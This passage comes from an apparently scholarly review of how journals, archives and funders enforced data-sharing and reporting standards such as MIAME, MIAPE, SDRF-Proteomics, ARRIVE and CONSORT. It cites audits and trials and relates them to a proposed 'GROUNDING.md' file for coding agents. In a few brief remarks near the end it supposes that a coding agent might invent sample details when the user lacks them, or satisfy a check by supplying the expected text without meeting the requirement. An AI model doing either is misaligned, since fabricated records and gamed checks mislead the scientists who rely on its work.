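Journal policies were often unclear about whether sharing was required. Of the 50 journals that Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues examined, only 22 explicitly made sharing materials or protocols a condition of publication. Another 22 asked for a statement of willingness to share or used phrases such as "authors are encouraged to" and "it is the responsibility of the authors". An author could read the second phrase as either a rule or advice.

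MIAME has a similar problem. In NCBI's summary, authors must provide "essential" sample details and "sufficient" annotation of the array, but what counts as essential depends on the experiment. The time of a blood sample may not matter in a study of tumours, but it could decide the result in a study of sleep. An author who leaves it out may honestly believe the record is complete. The word "valid" in the proteomics draft has the same problem.

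Authors who ignored the rule were also unlikely to be punished. *Plant Cell* warned that it could bar them from publishing there in future, but such a threat works only if someone notices the breach, and in practice journals often relied on readers to complain. Rork Kuick, who reuses such datasets, commented under the Retraction Watch article that he reports problems to journals several times a year and that the data sometimes appear afterwards. But he complains in only a minority of cases, because in a narrow field the authors could easily guess who had complained.

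Missing data may also be impossible to recover after publication. Witwer said in the Clinical Chemistry interview that when journals followed up, some authors could no longer find their data. Many of these experiments had used patient samples that would be hard to collect again. Even a severe penalty can't recover a lost file, whereas a check before acceptance would have caught the problem while the authors probably still had it. Witwer wanted journals to make sure that all the necessary data were available before peer review began.

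### What an editor can see and what takes an expert

An editor can verify an accession number without understanding the experiment. The rest of MIAME takes progressively more knowledge and time.

| Requirement | What someone has to do to check it |
|---|---|
| An accession number | Look for it in the manuscript |
| Raw and processed data | Open the record and see whether every sample has its files |
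| Sample details and design | Work out which details matter, then compare the record with the paper |
| Data-processing protocols | Judge whether someone else could repeat the steps, or try to repeat them |

GEO's curators do part of this work. According to NCBI's *Guidelines for reviewers and journal editors*, a curator assesses each submission before approving it and, if critical parts of MIAME are missing, tries to resolve the matter with the authors. Curators also look for obvious errors, such as duplicated or truncated tables. GEO normally approves accession numbers within five business days of a complete submission, according to NCBI's *Submitting data*, so most of the delay for authors probably comes from preparing the record.

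The curators usually don't have the paper, so they find it hard to tell whether an experiment's description is sufficient. They also don't analyse the data, and NCBI states that they cannot assess whether the paper's conclusions are valid or accurate. NCBI's *GEO Disclaimer* adds that NCBI cannot independently verify the validity or quality of the data. An accession number therefore shows that a record exists and has passed a basic inspection, but the record could still describe a badly designed experiment or contain wrong numbers.

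NCBI recommends that peer reviewers judge whether the description is adequate and ask the authors to correct the record if it isn't. Reviewers need a token to open a private record, and the author has to generate it and the editor pass it on. Witwer recommended that at least one reviewer with experience of large datasets verify the data or run a quick analysis. Kuick agreed, and blamed reviewers for the state of the papers in the audit. But reviewing is mostly unpaid, and he conceded that neither reviewers nor journals wanted to do such checks very often. Reviewers and journals could also each assume that the other, or a curator, had already checked.

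ArrayExpress automated some of the assessment. By 2014 it scored every submission against MIAME or the equivalent standard for sequencing, according to *ArrayExpress update*. The scores were meant to help users find high-quality datasets, but they came after the author had submitted the record and perhaps after the journal had accepted the paper.

Evidence on whether requiring an accession number makes authors share more data is weak. In *Public sharing of research datasets*, Piwowar and Chapman (2010) analysed the same 397 papers and found that authors were more likely to share data in journals with this requirement, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. They also compared journals by their written policies, and some editors may never have checked for the required number.

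An easy check can also give false assurance. Kuick noted that authors sometimes state that their data are in GEO when they aren't. Vaughan's sample hook has the same weakness because it only looks for a term in the code. Such checks work well against forgetfulness but do much less about an author or a program that supplies the expected text without meeting the requirement.

### Sequencing data

Researchers have since largely replaced microarrays with sequencing, which reads the RNA molecules themselves. MINSEQE, the reporting standard for sequencing experiments, closely resembles MIAME, but GEO enforces the two differently. GEO requires raw data in sequencing submissions, according to NCBI's *Submitting high-throughput sequence data to GEO*. It also introduced an automated check of the metadata, which describe the samples, for completeness, formatting and content. Raw data are also among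 MIAME's six elements, but the field for raw files is not mandatory in microarray submissions, according to *How far are we from the era of big data in transcriptomics?* (2025), a study of bacterial data.

Later counts suggest that this matters. *Human methylome variation across Infinium 450K data on the Gene Expression Omnibus* (2021) examined records from arrays that measure methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, and found raw files for only 36% of the samples. The share rose over time, from 3% for the oldest type of array to 43% for its successor and 63% for the newest. By contrast, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (2021) found some sample metadata for 98.8% of 448,827 GEO microarray samples and 98.2% of 241,691 sequencing runs.

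Checking only that some metadata exists is a weak test, since a vague label would presumably count. *MicroRNA biomarkers of type 2 diabetes* (2022), which examined the content, found that only 17% of studies described the array design well enough for others to repeat the work, and only 23% described the experimental design that well. It also found that 85% provided no raw array data. However, the review used a standard for PCR, a different way of measuring RNA, alongside those for arrays and sequencing, so some of the 85% may be PCR studies that had no array data to provide.

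The figures are consistent with authors supplying whatever the archive requires and being much less thorough about everything else. Requiring raw files for submission is close to a blocking check, and it doesn't depend on an editor remembering to look. But the two GEO counts include only records already in the archive, so they don't show how many sequencing papers had no data submitted at all, and the archive's requirement has no effect on those papers.

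### How much difference did the policies make?

Authors shared more often in journals with strong policies, but those journals also differ from others in ways that could explain the gap. In Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues' sample, the median impact factor was 15.1 at journals that made sharing materials or protocols a condition of publication, 12.7 at journals with non-binding instructions, and 9.8 at journals with no instructions. They caution that this pattern may come from the type of journal, because journals of experimental science tend to have both strict conditions and high impact factors.

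A made-up example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose that authors in prestigious journals share their data 60% of the time and other authors 30% of the time, whatever the policy. Suppose also that prestigious journals publish 80% of the papers under strict policies but only 20% of the papers under weak ones. The sharing rates would then be:

$$\text{strict: } 0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 54\%$$

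$$\text{weak: } 0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 36\%$$

The strict policies would seem to add 18 percentage points without having changed anyone's behaviour.

Piwowar tried to separate these influences by condensing 124 features of each article, its authors and its journal into 15 broader factors. Journal policy still predicted sharing after controlling for the other factors, including journal impact and the authors' experience, so policies probably had some effect of their own. But when Piwowar condensed the 15 factors into five, journal impact and journal policy were grouped into the same factor. The two are too closely correlated for this kind of analysis to separate their effects with much confidence.

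Two other factors predicted sharing better. One combined open-access publishing with the authors' own history of sharing data, and the other reflected whether the study concerned cancer or human subjects. Among articles that scored high on the first and low on the second, 37% had a linked dataset, compared with 14% of articles with the opposite combination. Patient privacy may explain part of the difference, but Piwowar thought the risk of identifying someone from microarray data was low and suggested that competition between cancer researchers or links to industry might also play a role.

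The measurements have problems too. Piwowar had no policy information for 4,107 of the articles, and used the journals' current policies in place of those in force when the papers came out. The search program may also have missed fewer datasets from strict journals. In the test on Ochsner's papers, it found 78% of the public datasets from journals that required an accession number and 65% of those from other journals. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). If it is real, sharing would look about 20% more common at the strict journals even if authors everywhere shared equally often.

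It would be more convincing to compare the same journals before and after they adopted a policy, or to assign the rules at random, as some later trials of reporting checklists did. For microarrays, the closest evidence is a rough comparison between periods. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (2007) looked at 85 cancer trials from January 1999 to April 2003, most of them from before the journals' mandates could have had much effect. Forty-one of the trials (48%) had publicly available microarray data, almost exactly the rate that Ochsner and colleagues found for 2007.

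The two samples are too different to prove that the mandates achieved nothing. The cancer trials came from a systematic review, whereas Ochsner's papers covered all kinds of microarray research in 20 journals. The samples clearly differed in where the data were stored. In the earlier sample, 28 of the 41 datasets were on laboratory websites and only a handful were in GEO or ArrayExpress. By 2007 those two archives held 88% of the public datasets. Piwowar's program searched only those archives, so part of the rise from under 5% to 30–35% probably came from authors who would otherwise have used their own websites. That is still a gain, because a laboratory website can disappear when its owner moves or retires.

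The rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, had even less visible effect. Since 2003 the NIH had required a data-sharing plan for large grants. Piwowar and Chapman estimated that this policy applied to 19% of the 397 studies and found no association between the requirement and sharing. In the larger study, having more NIH grants was associated with more sharing, but the factor for large grants, which the policy covered, was the only one of the 15 factors without a statistically significant association.

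Sharing was uncommon even among studies with NIH grants of more than a million dollars a year, awarded or renewed after the policy took effect. Piwowar considered this consistent with reports that researchers didn't take the policy seriously because nobody enforced it. Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues also found little difference by funding. Among papers under a journal policy, 15% of those with US government funding had full raw data online, compared with 12% of the rest. The NIH had asked researchers for a plan, but they could write a good one and never carry it out.

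### Withheld data and weaker studies

Authors who didn't share their data also tended to have weaker studies. In Witwer's audit, papers with full data submission had higher average quality scores than those with partial submission or none. Non-compliant papers were twice as likely to come from experiments with a sample size of one, and papers that described their design vaguely tended to have few repeat experiments. The quality score had no obvious link to the journal's impact factor, which ranged from about 1 to 30.

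Witwer suggested in the interview that researchers who doubt their data may not want others to look too closely, perhaps without fully realizing why. He did not think that most were trying to mislead anyone. A careless or hurried team might also run too few repeats and neglect the paperwork, without wanting to hide anything. We can't tell from the association which explanation is right, and it is no reason to think that forcing the same team to upload its files would have improved the experiment.

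Access to the data also does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results. In an editorial that Retraction Watch quotes, the statistician Keith Baggerly cited a survey of 18 microarray studies in which the investigators could get the data for ten but could reproduce the quantitative results of only two. Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues note that such failures often happen because authors have not fully described the data or how they processed them. Full MIAME compliance should help because it includes the processing protocols, but an accession number alone would not.

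Access to data does let other people find errors. Witwer reported that reanalysis of several non-compliant papers did not fully support their conclusions. One of them, a 2011 *PLOS ONE* paper on how cells respond to HIV and other infectious agents, was retracted. The researchers had followed the software's instructions for excluding microRNAs that didn't meet their detection criterion in most samples, but the software then used the excluded microRNAs as controls, and the analysis identified microRNAs that were not statistically significant. MIAME has no rule against this mistake. A software check that rejected excluded microRNAs as controls would have prevented it, even if the person running the analysis had never heard of the problem.

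## MIAPE and data deposition in proteomics

Leading journals made MIAME a condition of publication within a year or so. MIAPE, the proteomics standard, never became one, and in 2015 no proteomics journal required it. Yet researchers now deposit more than 10,000 proteomics datasets a year in public archives, and some analysis programs generate part of the documentation automatically. Palmblad and colleagues want coding agents to apply their field's rules without the user having to know them, so it matters whether proteomics researchers complied because journals told them to or because their software automated the work.

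### A checklist in modules

Taylor, Paton and colleagues (2007) set out the principles behind the standard in *The minimum information about a proteomics experiment (MIAPE)*. Most of the 29 authors worked at universities and research institutes, but a few worked at companies, including the instrument makers Bruker and Applied Biosystems. The group wanted each module to ask for enough information for a reader to evaluate the conclusions critically, without being so burdensome that few people would use it. The Proteomics Standards Initiative (HUPO-PSI) would draft the modules, and experimentalists would test whether a laboratory could realistically collect the information. Members would vote on any unresolved disagreements at the next annual meeting.

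The module on mass spectrometry informatics covers the step at which the false discovery rate (FDR) arises. A laboratory would report its FDR threshold and method, the program that matched spectra to peptides, the program's version and settings, the database searched, any quantification and the quality-control measures. MIAPE lists the information that should accompany data when someone shares them, but it doesn't require the laboratory to make any data public.

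Taylor and colleagues also planned a module on study design and samples, which would have covered the origin of the biological material and the number of replicates. They left it to develop jointly with other fields, because a description of a mouse, for example, is useful in those fields too. HUPO-PSI's list of MIAPE modules covers gels, chromatography, mass spectrometry and data analysis, but still has no module for study design or samples, the details that proteomics datasets most often lack today.

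### What the journals asked for

Taylor and colleagues predicted that neither journals nor funders would require MIAPE until tools and databases made it easier to follow. They were right about the journals, at least for the first eight years. In 2015, according to Deutsch and colleagues, a few proteomics journals recommended MIAPE and the rest didn't mention it.

Some journals wrote their own guidelines instead. *Molecular and Cellular Proteomics* (MCP) published its first set in 2004, before MIAPE existed, and the journal *Proteomics* followed. Both included advice on how to do the experiments as well as what to report. HUPO-PSI compared these guidelines with its finished modules and found that the modules already contained all the reporting items. Authors who followed either journal's rules could therefore meet some of MIAPE's requirements even if they had never heard of it.

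MCP went further than most journals in enforcing its rules. *On Credibility, Clarity, and Compliance* (Burlingame, Carr and colleagues, 2015), an editorial in the journal, recounts that MCP began with recommendations and later had someone check every submitted manuscript. The checkers looked only at whether the required information was there and left its quality to the reviewers. A substantial number of manuscripts still failed at least one check, and this had not improved significantly since the checks began. Authors often left out the version of their software or of the database they had searched, or forgot to give reviewers a password for the data.

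This is weaker evidence against checking than it may seem, because the editorial gives no percentages and describes manuscripts before authors had corrected them. If the checkers sent back every incomplete manuscript, published papers could comply almost perfectly even if new submissions never improved. Similarly, a coding agent might break a rule in every session and fix its code each time a test failed.

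The journal was responsible for some of the failures. Its editors admitted that the instructions to authors were badly out of date or uninformative. They had also made a difficult demand of authors who identified a protein from a single peptide, who had to supply the spectrum with its significant peaks labelled so that readers could judge the evidence. Many authors met the rule with one large PDF of screenshots, which made it hard to find the relevant spectrum and impossible to reanalyse the data. Others wrongly assumed that depositing their raw data would be enough.

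MCP had also announced that authors must deposit their raw data, but it suspended the rule after files at one of the main archives became corrupted. It restored the rule on 1 July 2015, by which time several other archives were available. Authors now had to deposit their data and say where the files were when they submitted a paper, or the review would not go ahead. The journal could impose this blocking check only because the archives had become reliable enough.

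### How well did authors follow MIAPE?

There appears to be no audit of proteomics papers against MIAPE comparable to the audits of MIAME. Without a compliance rate, nobody can say with confidence whether authors followed the standard.

Orchard, who works at the institute that runs the largest proteomics archive, judges that published papers generally meet MIAPE's technical requirements because journals ask for much the same information. Many authors still fail to describe their samples or explain which sample belongs to which file. Orchard's judgment is an informed impression, but it doesn't show whether MIAPE added anything to the journals' own rules.

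*lesSDRF is more* (Claeys, Van Den Bossche and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest thing to a count. Seven biotechnology students searched that archive's records and the accompanying papers for basic information about 241 datasets from a random sample of its projects. They recorded the species, the tissue and technical details such as the instrument and the protein modifications included in the search. Both sources had major gaps and sometimes conflicted, especially about the tissue. Information about modifications was often incomplete in both, so Orchard's verdict on technical reporting may be a little generous.

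Deutsch and colleagues concede that MIAPE spread less widely than HUPO-PSI had hoped. They note that some people found it too demanding, but they mainly blame a lack of software that makes compliance easy. The people behind a standard may be inclined to blame the tools, and nobody has tested this explanation. Some software did exist. *A DIGE study on the effects of salbutamol on the rat muscle proteome* describes the MIAPE Generator, a free website with drop-down lists and reusable templates, but scientists still had to fill in a series of forms.

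### Deposits in public archives

Meanwhile, the field was building a system for sharing the data themselves. Since 2012 the main archives, now six, have worked together as the ProteomeXchange consortium. The largest, PRIDE at the European Bioinformatics Institute, holds 77% of all datasets. Every submission must include the raw files, the processed results and a short description of the dataset as a whole.

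Data deposition has grown rapidly. *The ProteomeXchange consortium in 2026* (Deutsch, Bandeira and colleagues, 2025) counts 64,330 datasets up to the end of June 2025, nearly half of them from the previous three years. Researchers submitted 10,686 in 2024 and 6,294 in the first half of 2025.

These figures don't give a compliance rate, because they leave out the papers whose authors deposited nothing. Nor does a deposit always become public promptly. The archives keep a dataset private while journals review the paper, and 20,082 datasets were still unreleased in June 2025. That is more than researchers had submitted in the preceding 18 months:

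$$20{,}082 - (10{,}686 + 6{,}294) = 3{,}102$$

At least 3,102 datasets had therefore been private for more than a year and a half. Some of the papers may never have been published, and others may have been published without the authors telling the archive.

Sharing data also required common file formats, because each maker of mass spectrometers used its own. HUPO-PSI's first attempt, mzData, took so long that a research institute in Seattle released a simpler format, mzXML, which was already in wide use when mzData appeared. The two groups then combined their work in mzML, released in 2008. Something similar could happen with grounding documents if an unofficial file becomes popular while a standards body is still discussing its own.

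The later format mzIdentML, which stores peptide and protein identifications, can hold the information MIAPE specifies. HUPO-PSI publishes tables showing where each item from MIAPE or MCP's guidelines belongs in the file. But a file can be valid without those items. According to *Controlled vocabularies and ontologies in proteomics*, developers can set a validator to different levels of strictness, from a "minimal sensible file" to full MIAPE compliance. Someone still has to decide which level an archive or journal will require.

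### The missing sample details

In 2021 the field introduced SDRF-Proteomics, a table that links each data file to a description of the sample it came from. File names alone are often not enough because, as *Facilitating analysis and dissemination of proteomics data through metadata integration in MaxQuant* explains, a laboratory may measure several samples together in one file or spread one sample over several files. MIAME requires a similar link between data files and samples for microarrays.

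PRIDE recommends the table but doesn't require it, and at first very few authors supplied one. Claeys and colleagues found that submitters had included an SDRF file with only 156 (1.6%) of the 9,671 datasets submitted between mid-2022 and their 2023 study. Volunteers later annotated another 220, which raised the share to 3.9%.

A more recent audit, *How Reusable Are Public Proteomics Datasets in Practice?* (2026), assessed whether another researcher could work out which samples belonged to which experimental group in 500 ProteomeXchange datasets.

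| How clear was the experimental design? | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear from the deposited description | 135 | 27% |
| Could be inferred from the names of samples, files or columns | 195 | 39% |
| No reliable information | 170 | 34% |

Only 81 of the 500 (16%) had both a clear design and further details such as age, sex or disease severity. The 27% doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 1.6%, because this audit accepted descriptions in any format.

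PRIDE checks the SDRF files it receives. For example, an author who used a cell line must give its official identifier, according to *BioSamples database* (Gupta, Liyanage and colleagues, 2025). But an author can avoid the check by not sending an SDRF file, just as deleting GROUNDING.md disables Vaughan's sample hook.

The shortage persists even though researchers widely recognise it. In *Computational Proteomics*, Gundry, Palmblad and Wilhelm report that experts at an August 2025 seminar complained that most datasets lacked standardised descriptions suitable for clinical use. Magnus Palmblad, one of the seminar's organisers, is also first author on the GROUNDING.md proposal.

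*Unlocking the Next Decade of Proteomics with Standardized, Structured Metadata* (Van Den Bossche, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage partly to a lack of reward and enforcement. The information is also often split between the laboratory, the facility that ran the instrument and the data analyst, so there may be no one person who can complete the table.

Archives are trying to fill some of the gaps themselves. The Japanese archive jPOST drafts SDRF files from its records and the published papers, then asks the authors to correct them. Authors who do so can publish the result as a citable data paper. PRIDE uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to annotate datasets from studies that combine several kinds of measurement, according to *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*. Neither method can recover information that was never recorded, such as a patient's age.

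### Instructions or tools?

Compliance differs a great deal between kinds of information, and so do the rules and the tools.

| Information | Is it compulsory? | Who or what supplies it? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | At most journals | The instrument records it and the author uploads it | Routine |
| Software versions and settings | At some journals | The program has them, but authors often copy them by hand | "Generally good" according to Orchard, but with frequent gaps in MCP submissions |
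| Sample details and design | Usually only recommended | Someone has to enter them | Design clear in 27% of datasets |

Raw data are compulsory and fairly easy to supply, while sample details are neither. The pattern could therefore be due to enforcement or to ease, and evidence for either explanation has to come from elsewhere.

Requirements probably drove the growth in deposits. Deutsch, Bandeira and colleagues attribute it to funders' and journals' rules and to researchers' trust in the archives, and Van Den Bossche and colleagues also give journals much of the credit. Springer Nature's *Research data policy* requires researchers to submit proteomics data to a ProteomeXchange archive. The Protein Analysis Facility's *Upload of proteomics data to repositories* (2026), a guide from a Swiss university, tells researchers that most journals now require deposition before accepting a submission.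 Uploading a dataset takes deliberate effort, so convenient software alone probably wouldn't have made it routine.

The slow uptake of SDRF-Proteomics also suggests that convenience isn't enough to get a standard adopted. In 2023, Claeys and colleagues released lesSDRF, a free tool that guides users through the table, but in January 2026 Van Den Bossche and colleagues still described adoption as limited. In teaching slides about PRIDE, Jung argues that even user-friendly tools can't make up for a lack of motivation. Jung compares manual checks of submissions to policing and says they do help.

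lesSDRF is a better form, but the case for tools is strongest where nobody has to fill one in. Many MCP authors forgot to state the version of their software, which the software could have recorded. PeptideShaker, a program for interpreting search results, can draft a paper's methods section from the user's settings. A user who knows nothing about MIAPE could meet several of its requirements this way.

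Two of the field's most popular search programs, MaxQuant and MSFragger, can now produce SDRF files too. They can fill in their own settings and the file names, but not details such as a patient's age unless someone enters them. While PRIDE still treats the file as optional, researchers could run a fairly clean test of whether defaults are what matters by comparing deposits from users of each program before and after the feature arrived. If defaults are what matters, the technical columns should fill up quickly while the sample columns stay mostly empty.

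Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that requirements got researchers to deposit their data, while the tools largely determined how much documentation came with it. This is encouraging for grounding documents when the agent has the information. An agent could easily make every program it writes record the program's version, the FDR threshold and how the FDR was estimated. It would have to ask the user for sample details, and it might invent them if the user didn't know.

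Automatic reporting also doesn't make the analysis correct. If a program underestimates its error rate, an automatically written methods section will repeat the underestimate.

When the developers of MaxQuant add an export function, everyone who installs the new version gets it. If scientists instead ask coding agents to write a new program for each project, each agent has to build the function again. A grounding document could include an instruction to do so, but the result would depend on the agent following it every time.

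## Reporting checklists tested in trials and before-and-after studies

Medical and animal research offer better evidence than the records of MIAME and MIAPE on how far journal policies change what authors do. Journals with strict MIAME or MIAPE policies also differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the policy. In medical and animal research, some journals have randomly assigned manuscripts to different editorial procedures, which makes the groups of papers alike on average. Others introduced a rule on a known date, so researchers could compare papers from before and after.

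Most of these studies concern two standards. ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), published in 2010, lists 20 items that a paper on live-animal research should report, including the animals' housing, the group sizes and how the researchers assigned animals to treatments. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, lists what reports of randomised clinical trials should include. Its latest revision, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, cites extensive evidence that trial reports are still incomplete.

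### A required checklist that nobody checked

The largest trial, IICARus, took place at *PLOS ONE*, which was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals. The journal randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts from March to June 2015 into two groups (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*). One group went through the usual process. Authors in the other group received an email saying that their paper could not go any further until they completed an ARRIVE checklist, and asking them to give the page where they had dealt with each item.

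The checklist was a mandate, not a blocking check, although the email made it sound like one. If authors still hadn't sent a checklist after one reminder, the journal let the paper through. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts at any stage.

Of the 332 papers in the checklist group that the journal accepted, 301 (91%) came with the completed form the email had asked for. Trained assessors who didn't know which group a paper belonged to then checked all 672 accepted papers against ARRIVE, which the team had divided into 38 smaller items. No paper in either group met all of them. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items under the usual process and 39.5% with the checklist.

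Full compliance is very hard to achieve with a list this long, so the results for single items are more informative. Only one item improved by a statistically significant amount. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as food, water and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors usually know these details and can add them in a sentence. The share reporting whether anyone had assessed the results blind, without knowing which animals had received the treatment, hardly changed (18.8% and 19.2%).

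A small general improvement from the checklist is plausible. The checklist group did at least slightly better on 29 of the 38 items, worse on six and the same on three, though this is weaker evidence than 29 separate successes because the items come from the same papers. Hair and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on an item, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. They judged that only a large effect would justify the extra work for authors. The requirement also added three days to the median time that papers spent in the editorial office.

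If 91% of authors completed the form and their papers barely improved, many of the forms must have been filled in wrongly or very generously. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, using 12 clinical trials from journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that matched the paper on all six items examined.

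In one of these papers, the authors ticked the item on allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment hidden from whoever enrols the patients. They wrote only that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't explain how anyone kept the assignments hidden. They may have believed that this was enough. Blanco and colleagues also suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers, in which case a form that nobody verifies could be slightly worse than no form.

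Twelve papers is a tiny sample, but studies of animal research have similar findings. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found 18 papers from 2018 that claimed to follow ARRIVE, none of which came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, and some of the checklist entries didn't match what the paper reported.

### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013 the Nature journals began to require a checklist for papers in the life sciences, and the results were much better. Authors completed it while revising their paper. Among other things, they had to say whether they had:

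- assigned animals or samples to groups at random
- assessed the results blind
- calculated in advance how large a sample they needed
- excluded any animals or samples from the analysis

*Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) reports a study, called NPQIP, that compared 443 papers published in Nature journals before and after the change with 436 papers on similar topics in other journals. The team removed names and dates so that assessors couldn't easily tell which papers came after the change. The table shows the share of papers on animal experiments that addressed each item.

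| Matter | Nature journals before | Nature journals after | Other journals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 12% |

The share of papers that addressed every item relevant to them rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, only one paper did so in each period. The team had originally hoped for 80%, which would have required about 95% compliance on each of the four items.

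This was not a randomised trial, and the Nature journals may have changed in other ways at the same time. Many of the comparison papers came from less prestigious journals, most often *PLOS ONE*. But *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a journal of more similar standing, and also linked the checklist to better reporting. Since reporting elsewhere hardly changed, the checklist and the editorial attention that came with it are the most likely cause of the improvement.

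The rule only required authors to report whether they had taken these precautions, so a paper that said "no blinding was used" complied. Most of the papers that complied reported that the researchers had not taken the precaution. After the change, 63% of papers mentioned blinding, but only 23% said that the researchers had used it, up from 4%. Similarly, 64% mentioned a sample size calculation, but only 15% said that the researchers had made one, up from 2%.

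Such admissions help readers decide how far to trust the result. But authors received the checklist after doing most of their experiments, so it could hardly have changed how they did them. Some of the rise from 4% to 23% probably came from researchers who would have worked blind without the checklist but not mentioned it. An admission would not satisfy a validity rule such as the FDR constraint in the GROUNDING.md draft.

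Compliance with some older requirements remained weak even at these journals. *Nature* had required public deposit of microarray data since December 2002, but in the NPQIP sample only 12 of 33 relevant papers from the Nature journals gave an accession number before the checklist. Afterwards 21 of 38 did, a difference that could be due to chance.

### CONSORT, from endorsement to an editor's email

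Studies of CONSORT cover a wider range of enforcement. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In the main comparison, journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

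None of the evaluations assigned journals or papers at random, so they share the weakness of the comparisons of MIAME policies. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT whether it recommended the guideline or required authors to submit a checklist. Too few journals published their procedures for them to find out which ones verified compliance. Three of the five authors lead the group that produces CONSORT, though they acknowledged that reporting remained poor. In animal research, *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that supported ARRIVE and journals that didn't.

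In January 2008, CONSORT's developers published a version for abstracts. Five leading medical journals responded in three ways, which made it possible to separate endorsement from enforcement. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* didn't mention the new version to authors, while the *BMJ* mentioned it but did nothing to enforce it. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* mentioned it and enforced it, either by emailing authors to ask for revised abstracts or by having assistant editors make the changes.

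Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts*, counted how many of nine often-neglected items appeared in each of 955 abstracts from 2006 to 2009. At the two journals that enforced the guideline, the average jumped by 1.5 items when enforcement began. By December 2009 it had reached 5.4, compared with about 3.5 if the earlier trend had continued. The other three journals showed no significant change. These included the *BMJ*, which told authors about the guideline, and *JAMA*, which didn't, so telling authors apparently had no more effect than not mentioning it.

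Hopewell and colleagues rightly allowed for the fact that the averages at the two enforcing journals were already rising before 2008. But two journals is a small sample, both had the staff to edit abstracts closely, and the assessors knew which journal they were reading. Some of the improvement came from assistant editors who rewrote the text, which is just as useful to readers of the abstract but isn't evidence that authors had learned the rule.

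### Someone compares the paper with the list

In two randomised trials, an expert checked manuscripts and told the authors what was missing. The first took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal that didn't ask authors to follow reporting guidelines. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) assigned 92 papers to the usual peer review, either alone or with an added report from a senior statistician. The statistician made about 13 suggestions per paper, and most closely followed the wording of a guideline.

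Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra report and 20% of the others. On the trial's main measure, a five-point scale of quality, the advantage was only 0.25 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). The extra report probably helped, but the result is inconclusive. Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of meeting high methodological standards so late in a project. For example, authors can't justify a sample size at that stage if nobody calculated it beforehand.

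The second trial, at *BMJ Open*, comes closest to isolating the effect of checking. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) included only papers whose authors had already submitted a CONSORT checklist, so both groups had completed the form. Although the checklist was compulsory, editors had sent four of the 28 eligible papers out for review without one. In one group, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well used the checklist to look for each of eight core items in the manuscript, then sent the authors a list of exactly what to add, with examples.

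After revision, papers given the extra check adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the other group. After adjustment for initial scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised papers given the extra check had a perfect score, compared with one of nine in the other group, which had started with a perfect score.

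The trial had only 24 papers, and *BMJ Open* rejected six of them after review, so nobody could see how they would have been revised. The team gave each of these papers a score of eight minus its initial score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success for the journal. Excluding the six papers raised the estimated benefit to 1.75 items. But if the three rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved at all, and the three in the other group would have become perfect, there was no benefit. This is very unlikely given how the other papers turned out, but it shows that a few manuscripts could change the result.

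Merely asking peer reviewers to check was much less successful. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to look for each one. Among 243 published trial reports, those whose reviewers got the email covered 69.3% of the items, and the rest covered 66.6%. Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

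*Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles*, an earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, had a similar outcome. Suggesting a guideline to reviewers had no significant effect, but adding a statistician did. Reviewers also have to judge a paper's importance and originality, and the email didn't make them account for each item, whereas the expert at *BMJ Open* only had to check the reporting.

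### Does checking explain the difference?

Several of these studies can be put on roughly the same scale by working out how much the share of reported items rose.

| What the journals did | Who compared the items with the paper? | Rise in items reported |
|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* required a checklist | Nobody | 3 percentage points |
| Seven medical journals sent reviewers a reminder | Reviewers, if they chose to | 3 points |
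| *Annals* and *The Lancet* had abstracts revised | Sometimes an assistant editor | 17 points |
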